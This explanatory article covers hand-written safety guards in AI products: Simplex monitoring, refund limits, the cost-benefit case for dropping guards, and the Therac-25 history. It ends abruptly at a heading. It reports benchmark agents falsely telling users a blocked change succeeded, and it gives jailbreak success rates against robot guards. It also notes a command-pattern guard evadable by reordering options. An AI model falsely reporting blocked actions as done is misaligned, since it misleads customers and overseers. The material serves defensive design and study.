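# Commercial pressure against non-learned safety components in AI products

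## What a non-learned safety component is

A non-learned safety component is a part of an AI product that people specified explicitly, rather than trained on data, to stop the product from causing a particular kind of harm. The idea is older than AI. A lift, for example, has an interlock that keeps the doors shut while the car is moving. In an AI product, the component usually works alongside a trained model. It may be a few lines of code that block any refund above a set amount, or a rule that applies the brakes when an obstacle comes too near.

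Many AI products used to depend heavily on non-learned safety components. Firms have since moved much of that work to the main model or to a second model that monitors it, and they have commercial reasons to do so. Hand-written rules need upkeep, add delay and sometimes block harmless activity, and many engineers believe that general learning methods eventually outperform hand-built structure. What a firm loses by removing a non-learned component depends on what that component could guarantee, which is often narrower than its defenders suppose.

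### Terms

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, like the speech recogniser in a phone. A non-learned component follows rules that people wrote, like the code that locks the phone after too many wrong passcodes. Most products contain both.

An end-to-end system is one in which a single model, or several that engineers train jointly, maps raw input to final output. The usual example is driver-assistance software that turns camera images directly into steering. In driving research, a system can now be called end-to-end and still contain hand-written parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows that many such systems keep structured intermediate maps and even safety filters, and that they count as end-to-end because their parts train together towards the final driving action. The term therefore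 describes how a system is trained and leaves open whether anything outside the model checks the result. Waymo, for example, runs a separate validation layer over the plans of its learned driver.

A guard is any component that can block or change what the main model is about to do. The common kinds are these:

| Term | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Accepts only input or output of a stated form and rejects the rest | A booking form that refuses "Tuesday-ish" as a date |
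| Validator | Tests a proposed output or action against stated conditions before it takes effect | An airline site that checks the fare conditions before it cancels a ticket |
| Permission rule | States who may take which action, and when | A shared document that only its owner can delete |
| Sandbox | Runs a program where it can reach only certain resources | A browser tab whose code cannot read the files on the laptop |
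| Learned guard | Screens outputs or actions with a trained model | A classifier that holds back a chatbot's reply if it looks like weapons advice |

The distinction between a parser and a validator is important for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline test environment where the cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. The environment parses requests but does not validate them, so a request with the right form goes through without an error. With a small model as the agent, 78% of the failures they observed were silent in this way.

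Some products combine these kinds of components. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* announced a tool that runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the host computer (a sandbox) and uses a permission rule to allow or deny each operation they request.

### Non-learned, deterministic and verified

People who argue for "deterministic guardrails" often have several properties in mind at once. A component is non-learned if people specified its behaviour, deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and verified if someone has shown that it meets a specification. A component can have any one of these properties without the others.

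In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that a language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The scores become probabilities, and a decoder picks a token, often using a pseudo-random number generator. If the weights, the input, the decoding procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment are all fixed, the model produces the same text every time, but it is still a learned model.

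This repeatability tends to fail in commercial services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. This happens mainly because servers process requests in batches of changing size, which changes the order of the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a fix that used rewritten low-level routines to make 1,000 runs of one model agree to the last bit. The fix reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and another team later brought the loss down to about 34%. A firm can therefore make a learned component deterministic, but this guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. A reworded request is a new input and may get a different answer. A deterministic model that wrongly pays out on a particular message will also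 do so every time it receives that message.

Hand-written code can be just as reliably wrong. Reddy and colleagues wrote a set of coded checks for the airline agent and audited each one against the correct course of action. The cancellation check fired 161 times and was right every time, but the baggage check fired 42 times, and 40 of those were false blocks, meaning it stopped something harmless. Both checks were deterministic, and the same people wrote them from the same policy.

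*Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the Amazon Web Services documentation, contains a smaller error. It gives a sample rule in Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, and states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less". The code tests whether the amount is below 500, so it wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500.

Verification can partly remedy this kind of problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether a team built the system right, and validation, which checks whether it built the right system. (Validation in this sense is a judgement about a whole design and has little to do with the validators in the table.) Cedar's engine is a good example of verified code. According to Imperial College London's *Cedar*, its developers prove safety properties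 about a formal model of the engine, then run millions of automated tests to check that the working code agrees with the model. But the engine will apply whatever rule a customer writes. One example rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* can never allow anything, because someone typed "and" instead of "or" and so required a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. Automated analysis catches that mistake, along with rules that allow everything and rules that contradict each other. The $500 rule has none of these faults. Its code doesn't match an English sentence, and a person has to read both to find the mismatch.

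### The Simplex architecture

When a component is too complex to verify, engineers can verify a simpler one and use it to monitor the first. This is called run-time assurance, and its classic form is the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose a team has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that allows it to reorder the items but not to add, delete or alter them. The system then checks whether the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the system uses the slow program instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever faults the fast program has.

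Vehicles and aircraft are harder, because no quick check can establish that a steering command is correct. The designer settles for checking whether a simple fallback could still save the vehicle after the command. Each control cycle then goes as follows.

1. The complex controller outputs a command. It may be a neural network, or a human pilot.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to.
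3. The decision logic tests the switching condition, which is whether the predicted state is recoverable.
4. If it is, the command goes through unchanged. If it isn't, the verified fallback takes control.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the danger has passed, or, in stricter designs, once a separate release condition holds, such as a human operator's consent.

A system can be within the safety rules and still be in a state that is not recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has hit nothing yet but can no longer avoid the wall by braking. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the present state, c the complex controller's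 command, b(x) the fallback's command, and F(x, c) the state that follows if c is applied. The rule is to apply c if F(x, c) lies in R, and b(x) otherwise.

The proof of safety assumes the system starts in R. If the command passes the check, the next state is in R because the monitor tested for that. If it fails, the fallback keeps the system in R. Either way, the next cycle also starts in R. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof, which is the main appeal of this design.

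In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a ground-collision system with a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up, recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

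The proof depends on conditions that can fail. The prediction F has to match reality closely enough. The fallback and the decision logic have to run in every cycle, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes one of them and voids the guarantee. R is hard to compute for complicated machines, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) still treats this as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The monitor also covers only the harm that its designers specified. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty route commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or crossing a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor built to prevent collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions,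 the same share as with no monitor.

### A refund limit of $100

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and its engineers put a $100 limit in code between the agent and the payment system. A customer asks for $140 back, and the model outputs a refund request for that amount. The code compares the amount with the limit and returns an error, so no money is sent. The comparison doesn't use the customer's wording, the model's reasoning, or any instruction hidden in an email.

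This is Simplex without the hard part, which is computing a set of recoverable states. A refund system doesn't need that set because, unlike a car at speed, it can fall back on doing nothing, which is nearly always safe and always available.

The limit guarantees that no single refund through this check exceeds $100. It doesn't cover store credit that the agent can issue by another route. If the amount field has no currency, a refund of 100 Kuwaiti dinars, which is more than $300, will pass. A crash in the check also removes the guarantee if the check is set to let the call through when it crashes, as Reddy and colleagues set theirs to avoid new false blocks.

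The code lets a wrong refund of $90 through because it has no information on whether the goods arrived broken. Engineers could add a validator that reads the order record and confirms that the customer paid at least $90 and has not already had a refund. That would catch some errors, but it could not determine whether the goods were broken, because no database holds that fact.

Many small refunds also pass. A $100 cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds, so n refunds can total $100 × n. Standard Cedar rules look at one request at a time and cannot express a running total, so Amazon added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can count and sum earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the total covers only one session, that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and that a new session starts a new count. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar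 to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) relays another gap, in a rule that caps transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed ones. If three $2,000 transfers arrive together, none has completed when the rule runs, so all three go through. Changing one word in the rule fixes this by making it add up requests instead of responses. Rules with memory also fall outside Cedar's automated analysis, so a company that uses them loses some of its ability to check them.

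The limit also doesn't govern what the agent tells the customer. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) put 19 current models in a simulated company behind a coded gateway that blocked every attempted change. The most common violation was a false claim, typically that a change had gone through when the gateway had just refused it. The agent in the imaginary shop might well tell a customer that $140 is on its way when the limit has blocked the payment.

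Suppose the code is replaced with a sentence in the model's instructions, "Do not refund more than $100." This makes large refunds less likely but does not rule them out, and the size of the effect depends on the model, the wording and whoever the model is talking to. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding company rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 286 out of 300 to 122. Some of the remaining violations occurred because the agents lacked facts they needed to apply the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) put an airline's policy in the prompt of a 26-billion-parameter model and found that 66.3% of its state-changing calls broke some clause (36.8% on a looser reading of the clause about customer confirmation). With a coded gate in front of the tools, the figure was 2.6%.

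An airline policy is much harder to follow than a single number, and a strong current model would probably keep to $100 in nearly every ordinary conversation. Sadon and colleagues' results suggest some caution about less ordinary ones. The four best models they tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed a violation in 22 to 24% of runs, though the tasks contained traps and the definition of a violation was much wider than breaking an instruction. The size of the possible loss also matters. If the coded limit lets a bad refund through, the loss is at most $100, but if a prompt fails even once, nothing limits the amount.

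A shop has good reason to use both the prompt and the code, because only the prompt can instruct the model to ask for a photograph of the broken vase, which is relevant to the $90 case.

### Hard cases

Some language-model services offer a decoder that permits only valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. At each step, a non-learned rule excludes every token that would break the format, and the decoder chooses among the rest using the model's learned scores. By the definitions above, the decoder is a guard, in effect a parser that works during generation instead of after it, and it may also affect the quality of the answers. It is a weak safety component because it checks only the format, so it would allow a refund request for $5,000 as long as the JSON is valid. If the engineers also set a maximum for the amount field, the decoder becomes a validator.

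A hand-written braking rule is harder to classify when a learned perception system feeds it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a Simplex design that hands over to a safety controller when the positions the car could reach overlap with an obstacle. The overlap test is explicit code, but if a neural network supplies the obstacles and misses a pedestrian, the test runs correctly on wrong data and the car drives on. The braking rule still counts as a non-learned component, but it guarantees only that the car brakes if perception reports the obstacle. The refund limit avoids this problem because it checks the same number that the payment system will pay. Some driving checks nearly avoid it too. Bhanot (2026), in *Why "End-to-End" AI Will Always Need Deterministic Guardrails*, sketches a validator that takes the speed limit from a stored map. If someone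 has repainted a 35 sign as 85, the code holds the car to 40 however the camera network reads the sign. The map can be out of date, but it fails for different reasons than the network does.

A human approval prompt has a non-learned part, the code that holds an action until someone clicks "approve", and engineers can verify that code. One of AWS's sample rules, for example, permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came through within the previous hour. The person who clicks is neither code nor a trained model, and nobody can verify them, so the prompt guarantees only that a click took place. Sha's example of an unverifiable component is a surgical patient who controls a morphine pump, which has to be safe whatever the patient does. An approval prompt instead relies on the person as the safeguard, and AWS warns of approval fatigue when a product uses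 such prompts as its main control.

A language model can also draft the rules. Yu and colleagues had a model translate two written customer-service policies, an airline's and a retailer's, into coded checks. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Such a rule still counts as a non-learned component when it runs, because it is explicit, anyone can read it, and it does not change when the main model does. The fact that a model drafted it is a reason to verify it before use. Simple automated checks found structural defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones, and repaired or rejected them. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes, and six of its 91 draft rules referred to inputs that their tools did not have.

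## The cost of rules and who pays for failures

Hand-written rules cost money to maintain, and firms often give this as a reason for replacing them with a model. Whether dropping a particular guard makes financial sense for a firm also depends on how much of the damage from a failure the firm would have to pay for. A guard can be worth its cost to society as a whole and still lose money for the firm that runs it.

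### The upkeep argument

The case against hand-written rules rests on five premises.

1. The situations that a product meets in the real world are unbounded.
2. Each new kind of situation needs a new rule.
3. Rules interact, so a larger set is harder to change.
4. The work needs engineers who know the system, and they are scarce.
5. A trained model spreads its cost over every customer and market, while a rule may serve only one.

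If all five hold, the cost of rules keeps rising as a product spreads, and at some point it is cheaper to let the model handle the cases.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) make this argument for driving in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. They call the range of driving scenarios "effectively unbounded" and describe engineers spending years on heuristics for rare situations that human drivers handle intuitively. They also complain of maintenance overhead, but they mostly mean calibrating and running a complicated set of sensors rather than editing rules. They give no figures for the cost of maintaining the rules.

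More data is available on the harness, the software around a language model that includes the prompts, tools, memory and checks that turn the model into an agent. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) examined about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and classed 26,174 of them, or 45%, as harness-related. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studied five major harnesses for coding agents and found release rates of more than two a day. When the researchers kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases, the share of software bugs that the agent could fix did not improve significantly. A manager might reasonably question the value of that work, but safety checks are only one part of a harness, and a bug-fixing benchmark wouldn't measure the benefit of a check that stops an agent from deleting someone's files.

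Rules tend to accumulate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged six weeks of a personal file repository that three AI agent tools edited every day. The rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it by about a third before it started growing again. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one kind of outdated documentation, another kind turned up within one to nine days. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 1,867 repositories. Among repositories with more than one version of a file, those that gained instructions outnumbered those that lost them by 2.42 to 1.

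But not every new case needs a new rule. Of the 118 agent failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log, 57 led to no new rule or check, because correcting the affected document was enough. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that the typical instruction file has two recorded modifications. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which most rule files for one coding tool never changed after they were introduced. A minority of busy projects probably accounts for much of the growth.

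Some evidence supports the premise that rules interact. Among n rules, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, which is 190 pairs for 20 rules and 19,900 for 200. Most pairs never apply to the same action, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran into several that did. One guard blocked a harmless edit because the accompanying note quoted a forbidden command. A background process, added to stop agents from working on old copies of files, set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times and sometimes caused conflicts in the middle of a session. Another rule required agents to put off inessential work near a deadline, which made them refuse tasks the author had set up to test a different rule.

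A shortage of engineers matters less than it did a few years ago, because models can now write the checks. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that generates executable checks, stores them in a library and adapts them for later tasks. On average, more than half of its tasks relied on generated checks. The first drafts needed review before use, because over 20% of those written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o contained vulnerabilities, according to a language model that judged them. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones probably do better, but a firm would still have to pay for the review. Checking whether an old rule is still needed has also become cheap. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi re-ran five past failures with and without their fixes, and the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

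Developers can spread the cost of a learned system across many countries. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that Tesla's driving software, which the company rebuilt around a neural network in 2024, now also runs in right-hand-drive countries such as Australia. Yet they expect the software to need adapting to each new country's signs, traffic rules and driving culture, and they report that it can mishandle speed limits that apply only at certain times. The cost of hand-written code can be spread too, since a refund limit costs little more to run in ten countries than in one once someone has handled the currencies. The larger difference is that a model developer recovers the cost of training from all its customers, while an airline that wants checks for its own baggage policy has to pay for them alone.

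A rule still needs upkeep after it is moved from code into a prompt. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, uses the term "prompt debt" for the liability that builds up when prompts have no owner, tests or documentation. An ordinary software test suite costs almost nothing to run, but each round of prompt testing costs money in proportion to the number of test inputs, the samples per input and the model calls per sample. With 500 inputs, five samples and four calls (invented figures), retesting after a one-sentence change takes 10,000 model calls. Dingler argues that firms underinvest in these tests because they can see the bill but not the benefit.

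Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched 93,142 program files collected by January 2024 for comments in which developers admit to leaving a problem for later. Prompts were the largest source of these problems specific to language models, but they accounted for only 6.61% of the sampled comments. The count excludes problems the developers hadn't noticed.

The growth figures from Hassanzadeh Aliabadi and Chakrabarti also describe mostly prose that a model reads, so they are evidence about prompts. They show that written instructions accumulate, and a firm that moves its rules from code into a prompt will have the same problem there.

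### Rules that bound outcomes

The upkeep argument is strongest against rules that describe behaviour, such as how a car should act when a cyclist approaches a junction from the left. The number of such rules can grow with the number of possible situations, which doubles with each yes-or-no feature of a scene. Ten such features give 1,024 combinations.

A rule that bounds an outcome limits what the product can do in any situation. A $100 refund limit, for example, applies whether the customer has a broken vase, a late parcel or a false story. The number of these rules depends on how many ways the product can cause harm, so engineers need more of them when they add a new power, such as issuing store credit, but not when customers bring new problems.

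Bounding rules are also easier to combine. If each guard can only block, an action goes through only when every guard allows it, so a new guard cannot allow an action that an old one blocks. At worst, the guards together block too much, as with the machine-drafted rule that blocked its own login tools. Behavioural rules can contradict each other, for example when one requires the car to brake and another requires it to keep pace with traffic.

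The two kinds also seem to age differently. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent that used to finish long tasks too early when its context (the text the model can take into account at once) was nearly full. Engineers added code to clear the context, but a later model no longer had the problem, so the code became unnecessary. The article still recommends dedicated tools for actions that need a security boundary, and suggests user confirmation for those that are hard to reverse. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, Hanchung Lee (2026) goes further and advises teams to plan on throwing a harness away after about 90 days, but still wants production systems to deny by default and allow only listed tools.

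Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's re-runs suggest the same thing, though there were only three per condition. A current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed four of the five tasks. In three of them, the old mistake didn't occur with or without the fix, but only one of those tasks properly tested whether a written rule had become unnecessary. In the fourth, the model left outdated file counts in the documentation every time unless a coded check compared the counts with the files. The check tests a fact that must always hold, and it doesn't depend on why the model got the number wrong.

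Code that only lists forbidden actions can have the same problem as behavioural rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard searched for the text of dangerous commands. It stopped all four attempts to overwrite shared history by force, but it would have missed another dangerous command if certain options came first. Each new way of writing a command would need its own pattern. A server setting that rejects every forced overwrite would work however the agent typed the command.

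Some harms are much harder to bound. No fixed limit on steering or speed makes a car safe, because safety depends on where everything around it is. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an Nvidia design that keeps a conventional rule-based driving stack beside the learned driver and switches to it when confidence drops. This shows that a large company still thinks rules are worth paying for, but maintaining a second driving system takes a lot of work. The objection to the upkeep argument is therefore much stronger for refunds than for driving.

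### When a firm keeps a guard

A firm's decision about a guard can be written as an inequality. The values in this table are invented, and the product is imaginary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Harm share: the fraction of the damage that the firm itself ends up paying for | To be found |
| e | Fraction of incidents that the guard prevents | 0.8 |
| p | Incidents per action without the guard | 1 in a million |
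| N | Actions per year | 10 million |
| L | Loss per incident | $200,000 |
| C | Yearly cost of building and maintaining the guard | $300,000 |
| f | False-block rate | 0.001 |
| v | Cost of one false block | $50 |
| d | Cost of delay per action | $0.001 |

Without the guard, the firm can expect p·N incidents a year. The guard prevents a fraction e of them, each of which would have cost L, so it averts e·p·N·L of harm, and the firm saves only its share s of that. On the other side are the fixed cost C and, for every action, the delay and the average cost of false blocks. A firm that only wants to save money keeps the guard if

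s·e·p·N·L > C + N·(f·v + d).

In the example, there would be ten incidents a year without the guard. The guard prevents eight of them, averting $1.6 million of harm. It costs $300,000 in upkeep, $500,000 in false blocks and $10,000 in delay, or $810,000 in total. Society is $790,000 better off with the guard, but the firm is better off only if it bears more than about 51% of the harm (810,000 ÷ 1,600,000).

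Suppose the firm would pay for 30% of the damage, and customers and bystanders would bear the rest. The guard then saves the firm $480,000 and costs it $810,000. Dropping the guard saves the firm $330,000 a year and costs other people an extra $1.12 million. This can happen even if everyone at the firm is careful and understands the risk. Liability law and insurance can change the result by raising the firm's share of the damage.

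The break-even share is sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Harm share above which the firm keeps the guard |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Upkeep is free (C = 0) | 32% |
| Half as many false blocks | 35% |
| Ten times as many actions | 34% |
| Incidents twice as likely | 25% |
| Incidents half as likely | 101% |

In this example, false blocks cost more than upkeep. They alone cost the firm with a 30% share more than the guard saves it, so the firm would drop the guard even if a model wrote and maintained it for free. A simple bound like the refund limit might do far better, since it needs little upkeep and may seldom block anything the shop wanted to allow.

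The row with ten times as many actions also qualifies the claim that only models spread their cost. The guard's fixed cost per action is C/N, which shrinks as the product grows. Below about 2.75 million actions a year, this guard wouldn't be worth having even for society as a whole. A large firm has a weaker case than a small one for omitting the guard because of upkeep costs, provided the same guard works across its markets.

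The last row gives the best argument for removing a guard. If a better model halves the rate of incidents, the harm averted by the guard falls to $800,000 while the guard still costs $810,000, so even a firm that paid for all the damage would do slightly better without it. But it is hard to know whether the rate has halved.

### What the inequality leaves out

A firm rarely knows p. If the true rate is one in a million, a trial of 100,000 actions has about a 90% chance of producing no incidents. Even a million actions without an incident would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as three in a million. At that rate, the example firm should keep the guard even with a harm share of 17%.

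Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, raises a more basic objection, that nobody can assign a probability to a specific software flaw that leads to a serious loss. Anyone who knew enough about the flaw to estimate its probability could fix it. Leveson reports that every software-related accident she had studied in 30 years came after a risk assessment that had persuaded decision makers it couldn't happen. As an alternative, she points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which doesn't accept probabilities about future events as evidence. The Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began, but had lost none in the programme in the 54 years since. The programme may have succeeded for other reasons.

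A firm that refuses to estimate p still has to decide whether to keep the guard, and dropping it amounts to betting that p is low. The firm can use the inequality to calculate how low p would have to be. With a 30% harm share, the example firm gains from dropping the guard only if incidents are rarer than about one in 590,000 actions. It can then check whether it has any evidence that they are that rare.

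Reputational damage gives the firm another reason to keep the guard. If each incident also costs the firm R in lost business, the left-hand side becomes e·p·N·(s·L + R). With s at 30%, the guard is worth keeping once R is just over $41,000. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, suggest that a manufacturer can turn safety into a competitive advantage, and observe that manufacturers have more incentive to satisfy customers than to satisfy government agencies. But R is large only if customers hear about the failures.

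Liability gives a firm less incentive to prevent very large losses, because the firm cannot pay out more than it owns. Its share of the harm from a catastrophe is at most its assets divided by the loss. For example, a firm worth $50 million might sell a product with a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $5,000, even if the law makes it liable for everything. The firm's records will also probably contain only small incidents, so an average loss L calculated from them would leave out this kind of event.

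The inequality also assumes that the firm bears the full cost of false blocks and delay. If customers bear some of that cost without complaining or leaving, the firm may keep a guard that does more harm than good.

### The Therac-25

Engineers were replacing independent safety checks with trust in software long before machine learning was common in products. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which the Canadian government owned. Leveson and Turner reconstructed its history from lawsuits and regulators' files. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six known massive overdoses caused deaths and serious injuries.

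The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because a metal filter absorbed much of the beam before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the full-strength beam came on without the filter in its path, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine operating safely. Its computer was added for convenience, and the hardware could run without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those hardware protections, relying on software for much of the protection instead.

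In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000. The display showed an underdose, so the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient died five months later. In April the same sequence of events happened to a second patient at the clinic, who also died.

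The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, which triggered the error, and the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the error only interrupted classes on the Therac-20 but killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked the hardware guard.

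AECL had several chances to add an independent check. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL didn't install one then. It blamed the overdose on a faulty switch, although its engineers never observed the switch failing. A clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

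After the Tyler accidents, AECL began correcting the software error that had caused them, but in January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. Leveson and Turner report that the final changes also included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The circuit limits the overdose to that pulse, whatever software error or hardware failure caused it. Ed Miller, an FDA official, later wrote that the agency could not be certain that all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

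Leveson and Turner cite no document that gives AECL's reason for leaving hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25, although people often explain the decision as cost-cutting. They had no access to detailed information about AECL's software development and management. They do write that companies increasingly decide that hardware interlocks "are not worth the expense", or else put too much faith in software, but that remark is about companies in general. AECL did face competition, and the Therac-25 was more compact and economical than its predecessor, but those savings came from a new way of accelerating the beam.

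There is better evidence that AECL trusted its software too much. Its safety analysis of March 1983 assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the calculation. The analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. If p in the invented example were 4 × 10⁻⁹, the guard would avert only $6,400 of harm a year and no firm would pay for it. After the Hamilton accident, AECL claimed that a change to the switches had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. When a hospital in Yakima later reported a suspicious burn, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital believed this, so the early accidents did little to warn other customers.

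The Therac-25 is an imperfect precedent for AI products because its software was hand-written, not learned. When AECL replaced hardware interlocks with that software, it exchanged one explicit mechanism for another and gave up a check that could work when the main controller failed. Leveson wrote in 2017 that software still often replaced hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and weapons, and often controlled the interlocks that remained.

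The share of the harm that AECL paid for is hard to establish, because at least two of the lawsuits ended in private settlements. If its engineers believed the figures in their analysis, a larger share would have made little difference to the original design. They would have considered an accident almost impossible, so the expected loss would have been very small even if AECL had to cover all of it.

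## Delay, interruptions and false alarms

The common complaint that safety checks make a product slow covers three problems. A check takes computing time, it may stop the product until a person responds, and it may block something harmless that someone then has to redo. In the earlier invented example for the firm's inequality, false blocks cost 50 times as much as delay. Measurements of real systems suggest that most hand-written checks take almost no time to run, so delay is usually a poor reason to remove one.

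### Computing time

The simplest coded checks search text for patterns or test whether a request has the right form. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed one check of each kind over 10,000 calls, using a dummy in place of the language model. The pattern search took about 0.24 milliseconds, and the form check, which repairs faulty tool calls, took about 0.11 milliseconds when there was nothing to repair. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Its rules took 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate for a coding agent whose average run lasted 25.4 seconds.

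Small classifiers take tens of milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for a guard that outputs a single token, either allow or block. Guards that write out some reasoning before they decide are slower, and the one in *StepGuard* (2026) takes 0.6 seconds per call. Full language-model judges averaged 1.2 seconds per call in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and 3.3 seconds in *AgentBouncer* (2026).

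Learned guards are getting faster. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured 7.88 seconds for a judge that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning. In *RealGuard* (2026), a new guard with 8 billion parameters took 57 milliseconds, while an older one of the same size took 792 milliseconds. But 57 milliseconds is still more than 200 times as long as the pattern search took.

Most of these figures come from the guards' own designers, who used different hardware, so a twofold difference between two of them means little. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison of six guards, all attached to the same simulated household robot. The guard that used only hand-written rules added less than 0.01 seconds per task. Two fine-tuned classifiers added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, depending on the set-up, and the three guards that called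 a general language model added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

Two of those three slow designs count as rule-based, and they show the main exception. One has a language model rewrite its safety rules for each new scene, and the other has a model reason about every movement before the robot makes it. The rules are quick to apply, but the model that prepares them is slow. The guard in *VIGIL* (2026) has the same bottleneck. It uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver takes 0.27 seconds, which is already slower than a small classifier, but 92.5% of the 4.38-second total delay comes from one model call that translates the policy into logic. A firm can store and reuse that translation.

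Isolation can also be slow. *Agent-Sentry* reports that in tests, CaMeL, which separates the planning model from the model that reads untrusted text, took 26.6 seconds per task, compared with 4.3 seconds for a system of hand-written rules.

With these exceptions, a firm that cares about latency has a stronger reason to drop a learned guard than a coded one. But the hand-written rules, the fastest guard in the robot tests, were also the weakest. Under attack, the robot carried out the harmful task in 47.7% of cases with no guard, 35.6% with the hand-written rules, and about 20% with the text-only classifiers.

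### A budget for 50 steps

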